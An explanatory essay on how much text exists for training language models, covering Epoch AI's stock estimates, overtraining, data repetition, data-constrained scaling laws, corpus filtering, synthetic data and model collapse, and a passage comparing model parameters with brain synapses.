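The usual figure for how much text exists comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study that they revised in June 2024, used Google's index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach. They estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive that supplies most open training sets, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

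250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

They simulated the uncertainty in each number and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mostly because the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Epoch AI adjusts the raw count in two ways to estimate the stock of text available for training. Experiments with filters suggested that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of the text without making their models much worse. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which in this estimate increases the stock by up to a factor of five. The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

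The 300 trillion therefore includes repeated tokens, since 10 to 40 percent of 510 trillion is only 51 to 204 trillion distinct tokens. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) separately estimated perhaps 40 to 90 trillion usable tokens in English, a similar order of magnitude. Stricter filters leave far less. Mohri and colleagues describe a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, which one widely used English-only filter reduces to 3.8 trillion. Four passes over those tokens come to about 15 trillion, too few for a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters.

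Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging two forecasts. One started from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and extended the historical growth of training sets, 2.4-fold a year. The other applied the square-root formula to a forecast of compute. In the median projection, demand catches up with the stock in 2028, when a training run uses about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The 80 percent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. They expect the stock to grow by no more than 10 percent a year, so new writing hardly delays the date.

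The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that about half of good training data had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. According to Epoch AI, two findings then changed the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated text, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and repeating data a few times does little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The revised dates are still in use. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites the range 2026 to 2032 from Stanford's AI Index for 2026. But the central date moved by four years in less than two years, and it could move again.

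### Overtraining

Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model, which rises with model size. A company that expects many users therefore often chooses a smaller model and trains it on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining.

A model with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training tokens (7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens) takes the same compute to train. The refit constants give it a loss of 2.03, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla, but running it takes a tenth of the compute. It has 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times as many as Chinchilla, so it is overtrained by a factor of 100. With compute fixed, the number of tokens grows as the square root of the overtraining factor.

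Villalobos and colleagues calculate that Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold and the 8-billion-parameter version nearly a hundredfold. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) describe 2,000 tokens per parameter as current practice for models that must be cheap to run in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Mohri and colleagues used 600 tokens per parameter for one of their projections, a ratio they took from DeepSeek V4. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are overtrained by up to a factor of 100, but they give no source.

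How close the limit is depends heavily on which of these ratios the largest models use. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need:

| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining factor | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 100 | 5 | 910 billion | 91 trillion |
| 600 | 30 | 370 billion | 224 trillion |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200 billion | 408 trillion |

In the last row, a training run no larger than those companies have already carried out would need more than the entire stock of 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI projected that the stock would last until 2027 with fivefold overtraining, but only until 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. No developer has announced a training set of that size. Either the largest models are less overtrained than Patel and Han suppose, as expected given the extra compute overtraining requires at that scale, or developers have been supplementing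 their data with repeated and synthetic text.

### What a second pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly text loses its value when a model sees it again. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the same data. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced *D* with D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

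D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R / R*))

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes), and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes | Worth, as a multiple of the distinct text | Worth of the next pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36% |
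| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |
| No limit | 16 | 0% |

In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Roughly a sixth more compute would make up the difference, according to the published Chinchilla formula.

Four passes over the same data have since become an ordinary choice. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the Loopie models, which were trained on 570 billion tokens four times, for a total of 2.28 trillion. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models trained on German text were still improving after seven passes over a small, carefully filtered dataset.

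The 2023 formula cannot represent harm from repetition. A model trained on the same text too many times overfits: it begins to memorise the text, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this, for instance after 44 passes, but left most of the overfitted runs out when fitting the formula, as Kim and colleagues point out.

The damage also depends on how much of the training set is repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the whole set. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* examines sets in which only a part is repeated, and finds the most harm when a medium-sized part is repeated many times. Repeating a large part a few times or a small part very often does less damage. Web text contains many accidental duplicates, so this can affect developers who never meant to repeat anything.

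On the other hand, small experiments may understate how many times a very large training set can usefully be repeated. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* proves that, for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. If language models behave the same way, R* is not a constant. The type of model also matters. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which use the method behind many image generators, benefit more from repeated text than standard language models do.

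### Fixed data and ample compute

According to Kim and colleagues, the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. They therefore asked how low the loss could go if a developer had a fixed amount of text but unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used just 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, the loss got no lower than 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

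Much of the trouble came from using too little weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step to discourage memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger models did better throughout the tested range, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Extrapolating to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models gave a loss of 3.17. With ordinary settings, a developer would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

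That figure depends on two extrapolations, the second built on the first. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single model can keep most of the benefit. A model with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of that ensemble's improvement.

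The compute is a bigger obstacle. Kim and colleagues' best single model was about twice as data-efficient. It had 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's ratio recommends for its data, and it made eight passes over that data. In the same proportions, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 105 trillion parameters and about 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP, 150 times the compute of the largest runs so far. Their largest experiments used 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves suggest that the advantage persists with more text, but nobody has tested it near 15 trillion tokens.

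Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, looked for a formula that includes overfitting. Theirs counts repeated tokens in full and adds a separate penalty:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U(1 + R))^β + P R N / U

The last term grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, because a large model memorises a small text faster. *P* sets its strength. (A fuller version has three more constants and lets the penalty grow faster than the number of repeats.) To test the fuller version, they asked three laws how best to spend 2 × 10^19 FLOP on 500 million distinct tokens, and trained the model that each one recommended:

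| Scaling law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

So beyond a certain amount of compute, a developer does better with a larger model and fewer passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a methodological choice in that earlier analysis. They also found that using ten times the standard weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent, which is consistent with what Kim and colleagues saw.

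Also in May 2026, Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, listed three ways in which the Chinchilla formula fails when data are scarce. Two are its faults at the extremes, the infinite loss without data and the absence of overfitting. The third is that it uses *D* both for the tokens a model sees and for the distinct tokens available, so it cannot tell ten passes over a trillion tokens from one pass over ten trillion. Their replacement writes *T* for the tokens seen and keeps *D* for the distinct ones:

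L = E + (L₀ − E) h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / T^β + c N^γ / D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of *h* stand for too few parameters, too little training, and too many parameters for the available text. When *h* is small, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's, and as *h* grows, the loss levels off at L₀. Bryant and Liu tested how well the formula extrapolates on nine sets of training runs covering language, images and physics, and it had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests.

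Their formula can also account for the price of data. In an illustration with a fixed budget, the best plan at web prices is a model of 4.4 billion parameters trained for about 3 passes over the text. When each token costs a thousand times more, as expert-written text might, the best plan is a model of 210 million parameters and 1,250 passes. This seems to contradict Lovelace and colleagues because the two papers vary different things. Lovelace and colleagues add compute to a fixed amount of text, whereas Bryant and Liu raise the price of text within a fixed budget, until text takes 86 percent of the money and little is left for compute. Bryant and Liu also record the lowest loss at any point in training, while Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end, after any overfitting has raised it.

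### The data wall as an argument

People who expect AI progress to stall for lack of text often speak of a "data wall". The argument needs five premises:

1. Lowering the loss further takes more tokens, in step with parameters.
2. Training compute will grow fast enough to use up the stock.
3. The stock of public text hardly grows.
4. Nothing else can take its place.
5. AI can't improve much unless pretraining does.

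The first is true only of the route that uses the least compute. A developer can keep enlarging the model on the same text, and Epoch AI estimates that, before they level off, the gains can match those from up to about a hundred times more compute-optimal scaling. Regularisation and ensembles can add further gains, but they take a lot of compute. People also learn language from far less text than any model, so learning language does not inherently require as much data as models now use.

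The second was a fair reading of the trend in 2024. Going from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP takes just under three years if compute grows fivefold a year. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth as much compute as the largest run, so the largest run is a poor guide to what every leading company is doing. Overtraining, by contrast, uses up text sooner.

The third premise is well supported. Villalobos and colleagues considered the option of paying people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

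Private text, images and video could add to the supply of training data. Educating Silicon estimates that stored instant messages hold 650 trillion tokens and stored email 1,200 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put social media platforms and messaging apps at about a quadrillion tokens each, but calculate that using all of this text would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Using it would also gravely violate people's privacy, and the text is divided among rival companies. Images and video are worth about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens respectively, if an image or a second of video counts as 30 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that this is not enough to prevent a bottleneck either, and it is uncertain how much a model learns about language from video.

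Repeating data undermined the 2022 forecast but barely affects the 2024 one, which already accounts for it. The 2024 forecast would change only if better methods of repetition gained more than the factor of five. The remaining option is synthetic data, which Villalobos and colleagues considered among the most promising ways around the data shortage, and it has no comparable limit on quantity.

The fifth premise is the weakest. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, so reinforcement learning can improve models for a while without any new web text. A shortage of text would still make better base models more expensive, and it would matter much more if gains from reinforcement learning ran out. The data wall is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend the Chinchilla curve beyond about 10^28 FLOP and assume no extra cost, but it does little to support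 predictions that AI will stop improving in a particular year.

### How training sets have grown

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were a lot in March 2022. Epoch AI's records list an estimated 4.9 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023, 15 trillion for Llama 3 in April 2024, and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. From Chinchilla to Qwen3, that is a 26-fold increase in about three years, or nearly threefold a year. Over a longer period and across all notable language models, Epoch AI estimates that training datasets grew 3.7-fold a year, well above the 2.4-fold that Villalobos and colleagues had used.

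The records don't clearly show what happened next. Two large Chinese models from the summer of 2025, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, used 16 and 23 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released on the same day, so the larger figure needs confirmation before anyone uses it to estimate a trend. Such totals can also include repeated tokens, as they do for Loopie.

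Companies disclose less than they used to. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the average score on a transparency index for AI developers fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, with training data among the most opaque categories. If the largest training set has kept growing 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, it will reach 300 trillion around the end of 2026. At 2.4-fold a year, it will reach that size in autumn 2027.

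## What data quality changes

The Chinchilla formula has a single variable for data, the number of tokens *D*, so a token from a chemistry textbook lowers the predicted loss as much as a token from casino spam. The formula still fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' runs because all the runs used the same mixture of text, and the constants *B* and β reflected how much an average token of that mixture reduced the loss. A developer who changes the mixture gets different constants, which the formula cannot predict.

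Loss is also a poor way to compare two datasets, since easy, repetitive text gives a low training loss to a model that may have learned very little. Researchers therefore consider one dataset better than another if a model trained on it with the same compute gets higher scores. They express the difference as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means that the better dataset gives the same score with a quarter of the compute.

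Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put quality into the formula as a number *Q* between 0 and 1:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β Q^γ)

In the simplest version, *Q* is the share of tokens that are not corrupted, and at Q = 1 the formula is the ordinary one. *D* tokens of quality *Q* are equivalent to D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. The three researchers added noise at seven levels to translated sentences and web text, and the loss followed the formula. The equivalent number of clean tokens fell less than proportionally with *Q*, so corrupting a tenth of the tokens had less effect than removing a tenth of the data.

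Real web pages are much harder to rank on a single scale than random noise is, because the best pages for one task may not be the best for another. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows this in experiments with a method it introduces, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which scores pages by how closely they resemble sample questions from chosen benchmarks and keeps the best-scoring tenth of the text. With ten standard benchmarks as the target, models trained on the selected text matched the scores of models trained on unselected text with 21 percent of the compute, a multiplier of 4.7. On one pool of text, the multiplier was 10.4 for easy school science questions but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. On 39 other benchmarks, models trained on the same selection averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for models trained with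 a standard filter. Developers who tune their data on popular benchmarks can therefore raise those scores faster than they raise general ability, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the scores will overestimate general ability.

### How a web corpus is made

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of Common Crawl documents that survived each step:

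| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracting the text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| Filtering by rules | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selecting by quality and topic | 3.15 billion |

Extraction removes a page's layout code and keeps the text. The rules then discard pages that come from blocked sites, are very short or very long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, or are not in English. Together these rules remove 85 percent of the documents, though none of them tests whether a page is true or well written.

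The team found exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of each document's text. Two thirds of the remaining documents were copies. Near-copies differ only in details such as a header or footer, and the team kept the most recent of each group. Finally, the team searched for passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus, mostly boilerplate. Removing them cut 14 percent of the text but hardly any whole documents.

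A small classifier then scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text. The team trained it to tell these examples, which included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, from ordinary web pages. "Quality" at this step therefore means something like "reads like a helpful explanation". In the BETR experiments, a simple classifier of this type sorted pages less accurately than larger ones (75 percent correct against 82), but it produced models at least as good, and nobody has explained why.

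Many developers keep only the highest-rated pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested the steps of the process one at a time and produced a widely used filter that works this way. The Olmo team instead divided the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and included pages from the better tiers more often. One example drops the bottom 40 percent of a topic and includes the top 5 percent seven times.

Finally, the developer mixes the web pages with other sources. To choose the proportions, the Olmo team trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts performance on each task from the mixture. They then used the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. The result is 76 percent web pages, 14 percent academic PDFs and 7 percent code. Science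 and software make up a much larger share of those web pages than of the web itself. Reweighting the web pages this way slightly lowered performance on 13 of 54 tasks.

### Patel and Han's comparison of data and models

In September 2026, Patel and Han measured how much of the progress in pretraining came from work of this sort. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which was made by applying a trained filter to a crawl of the whole web.

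The researchers combined recipes and datasets and trained models on each combination with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, choosing the best model size for each. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With the 2025 data, models needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the score reached with 10^19 FLOP on the 2019 data, a 12-fold reduction. At the same scale, replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold.

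Patel and Han describe improvements in recipes and data as mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding a fixed bonus for each recipe to a fixed bonus for each dataset accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the savings in compute don't multiply as independent savings would. Together, the 2025 recipe and data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold.

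The choice of tests also affects the result. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, parliamentary debates and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think such sources do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in English, and say that tests of coding or problem solving could have given very different figures.

They give several reasons to doubt that the ratio holds for large models. The largest training runs use about 50 million times as much compute as their own largest run. A small model has little capacity and wastes it on poor text, while a large one may be able to absorb the poor text and still learn the rest. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Finally, much of the work on training recipes was never meant to save compute at small scale. Methods that keep long runs stable,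 spread a model over thousands of chips or save memory make large runs possible, but an experiment at 10^19 FLOP captures almost none of their benefit.

These reasons suggest that the experiment overstates the importance of data at the frontier. However, it leaves out synthetic data and text that companies buy or commission, which could raise data's share again. Most of the datasets it compares are selections from the same crawl, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains.

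### How strict a filter should be

Other experiments support the suspicion that filters matter less as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) varied the filter for models that match images with captions. With the smallest training budget, keeping only the top 10 to 20 percent of the data worked best. With up to 20 times as much training, looser filters outperformed strict ones, because the model had seen the small, clean set too many times.

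Repetition is only part of the reason. The BETR experiments found the same shift in language models that never saw a page twice. The best share to keep, as a percentage of the tokens, rose with training compute *C* as

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

By this formula, the best share of text to keep is 4 percent at 10^20 FLOP and 22 percent at 10^23, where the best of the four filters tested kept 30 percent. Extended naively, the formula reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of what the largest runs use. But it describes text that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. The shift toward keeping more text was also much more gradual when a model of fixed size trained on more and more tokens, as overtrained models do.

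Mohri and colleagues went further and tested the raw crawl. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it, and trained models of different sizes on each for as long as it helped. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. They measured loss on three other collections of text, two of which consist of educational or textbook-like writing, so the test did not favour low-quality text.

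Deliberately adding documents made of random letters did little harm to large models. Adding documents with their words shuffled helped, given enough training, presumably because "France" and "Paris" still appear together. Text that looks reliable but is wrong should do damage, because a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. In a small check of pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

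For the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, one projection is that training on unfiltered data will start to beat training on data from a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs so far. The projection extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could easily be off by a large factor. Until compute gets near that level, filtering still improves results.

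*Repetition over Diversity*, the study of German text, seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it tested only small training budgets. Models that repeated a small, strictly filtered set kept outperforming models that saw fresh but random text, and a model with a billion parameters gained more from extra passes than one with 350 million. The study's largest run trained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. At that budget, the BETR formula would also keep just 7 percent of the text.

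### Synthetic data

Developers who want more good text than the web contains can have a model write it. The most common method is rephrasing. For example, in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each web document several times as a Wikipedia article. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, and training mixes the two in a fixed proportion. Other prompts have the model turn a passage into questions and answers or into a lesson. Textbook-style data depart further from the source, with the model writing a textbook explanation of a topic.

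Rephrasing works well enough to have become routine. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports gains of about 5 points, at least ten times the variation between repeated runs. Structured teaching formats beat plain paraphrase. Using a generator with more than a billion parameters added almost nothing for most prompts, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the form of the text rather than from knowledge a stronger model adds. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that a better rephrasing model does not reliably produce better data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb's rewrites outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Cosmopedia, an older synthetic collection, though that result comes from a team that curates data for other developers.

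The best share of synthetic text in pretraining data is unsettled. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found the lowest loss with about 30 percent rephrased text or, in small models, often less than 5 percent textbook-style text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, results peaked at 60 to 80 percent synthetic text. Some of the gap may come from how results were measured, since a model can improve on exam-like questions without getting better at predicting ordinary prose. Neither paper found that synthetic text could replace web text entirely, and according to the later one, the original pages preserve common sense and variety of language.

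In mathematics and code, developers can do more than rewrite existing text, because a program can check a model's solutions. The model generates many solutions, and only those that pass the check go into the training set. The check adds information that the model did not have. The Olmo team generated 100 new problems from each of 7,500 problems in the MATH benchmark's training set, with Python solutions and discussions of them. A short extra training run on an equal mix of this material and web pages raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Rewritten mathematical web pages raised it by 18.5 points. Both gains are relative to the model before the extra run, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training itself. Problems modelled on a benchmark will also help most on that benchmark.

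The same team used no synthetic text in the main stage of 5.9 trillion tokens, but made it more than half of a later stage of 100 billion tokens. They did this partly because of quantity and partly because such data can change test scores enough to hide the effect of everything else. Among the rephrased text in one large public collection, the question-and-answer pairs improved the model, while the four other styles did worse than natural text.

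### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on the output of other models get worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, 64 tokens at a time, and trained the next generation on that. After several generations with none of the original text, perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. By the fifth generation, output that began with church architecture could turn into nonsense.

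When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence per million and each generation writes a million sentences. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the fact. In the simple cases that Shumailov and colleagues analysed mathematically, enough repetitions leave a model that always produces the same output.

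That analysis assumes every generation discards the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the earlier data and adding the new text to it. They trained successive small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to them.

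For linear regression, the difference can be calculated. If the first generation's error counts as 1, generation *i* adds another 1 when its data replace the old, 1/*i* when they replace the old but the set grows each time, and at most 1/*i*² when they are added:

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Add to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
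| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

Adding more purely synthetic text slows the decay, but only keeping some of the original text stops it. Even Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor damage when each generation kept a random 10 percent of the original text.

The reply has limits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in the experiment, so the "real" data were already synthetic. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces, adding data greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Theorists also disagree about how much real text is enough. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, cites a claim that any lasting share of synthetic data does critical harm. It responds that keeping a fixed share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse, though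 this has not been shown to be necessary.

Model collapse is a weak reason to forecast that capabilities will soon stop improving, because developers still have older web crawls and they select and check the synthetic text they use. The risk is greater for new web pages, where AI-written text is unlabelled, and for knowledge that few people have written about.

### What the web leaves out

Filters can only select from what people wrote down. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a finished program doesn't show the debugging behind it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as a compressed record of the thinking that produced it, and proposes training a model to infer the missing thoughts and add them to the text. Reinforcement learning fills the same gap with the model's own attempts. Both methods work best where someone can judge whether an attempt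 is good.

People also leave details out of captions because they seem too obvious to mention. Someone who posts a photograph of a dog on a beach rarely adds that there is one dog, that it is to the left of the umbrella, or that no cat is present. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) traces the weakness of image-and-text models at counting, negation, and relations in space and time to this habit. A collection with ten times as many captions omits the same kinds of detail, and the researchers found that larger models and more data alone were unlikely to fix the weakness. But annotators who were asked for fuller descriptions of the same photographs mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often.

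The lack of data on office work is of more commercial interest. The web is full of finished spreadsheets but has very little on which menus people opened to make them. In April 2026, Meta began recording its American staff's clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train agents that use computers, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* says that Meta's models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that OpenAI had reportedly asked contractors to upload real work from earlier jobs. Such data are slower to gather than web pages because the people recorded can object. More than 1,500 people at Meta signed a petition against the recording, and the company then let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for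 an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

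## Comparing model parameters with brain synapses

A forecaster who expects larger models to do more also has to say how large is large enough, and the usual reference point is the human brain. Brain cells called neurons pass signals to one another through connections called synapses. The strength of a synapse changes as an animal learns, much as a parameter changes during training. According to the counting argument, a synapse does the job of a parameter, so a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should match a human. More generally, the model needs

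N = m × f × S

parameters. *S* is the number of synapses in the brain, *f* is the share of them that serves the abilities in question, and *m* is the number of parameters it takes to do the job of one synapse. The simplest version sets both *f* and *m* to 1.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the simplest version of this comparison in February 2024, using a cat instead of a person. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his arithmetic. A cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses, which is roughly the number of parameters in the largest language models of the time. LeCun used this match to argue that size is not enough. If models were already as large as a cat's brain but still less smart than a cat, he argued, they must lack "something conceptually big".

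In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose hardware with a neural network's parameters built into a solid material such as glass, and they use the brain's synapse count to motivate building it very large. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and real neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones, so they think human-level intelligence may take 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. They add that they don't know whether future AI will need models that large.

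### Counting neurons, synapses and parameters

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence does not justify such a precise number, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

The number of synapses is less certain still, because researchers calculate it from the number of neurons and the average number of synapses on each. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain:

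20 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses = 1.4 × 10^14

The neocortex makes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume and uses about 44 percent of its energy. If its share of the synapses lies between those two figures, the whole brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Some sources give 7 × 10^14 because they multiply 7,000 synapses per neuron by all the neurons in the brain. That is probably a mistake, since most neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses each.

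Both numbers in the calculation, neurons and synapses per neuron, are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, and within each study some people had at least twice as many as others. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of the two numbers, on the grounds that each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. People who compare parameters with synapses usually quote a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, as Mordecki (2026) does in *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics.

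Parameter counts are exact when developers publish them. Google reported 540 billion for PaLM, and Meta reported 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Many leading models have only rumoured counts. One unconfirmed report describes GPT-4 as eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Wright and colleagues estimate that today's largest networks have about 10^12 parameters. The AI Impacts estimate gives the brain 180 to 320 times as many synapses as these networks have parameters.

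### What a synapse can store

A synapse is noisy, so its strength can hold only a limited amount of information. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from the sizes of synapses in rat brain tissue, that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, but they can usually compress a trained model to 8 bits per parameter, and sometimes to 4, without making it much worse. At 8 bits, a model with 10^12 parameters takes up one terabyte. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the human brain's synapses would hold 106 to 188 terabytes. Counting bits instead of connections therefore narrows the gap between the model and the brain by less than half.

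The linguist Mark Liberman objects on Language Log that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is much more complicated than a single parameter. He also says it isn't clear how much this complexity matters. Most attempts to find out have studied the whole neuron.

### How much one neuron computes

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A real neuron receives its inputs along branches called dendrites, where inputs that arrive close together can strengthen one another before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much difference this makes by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020).

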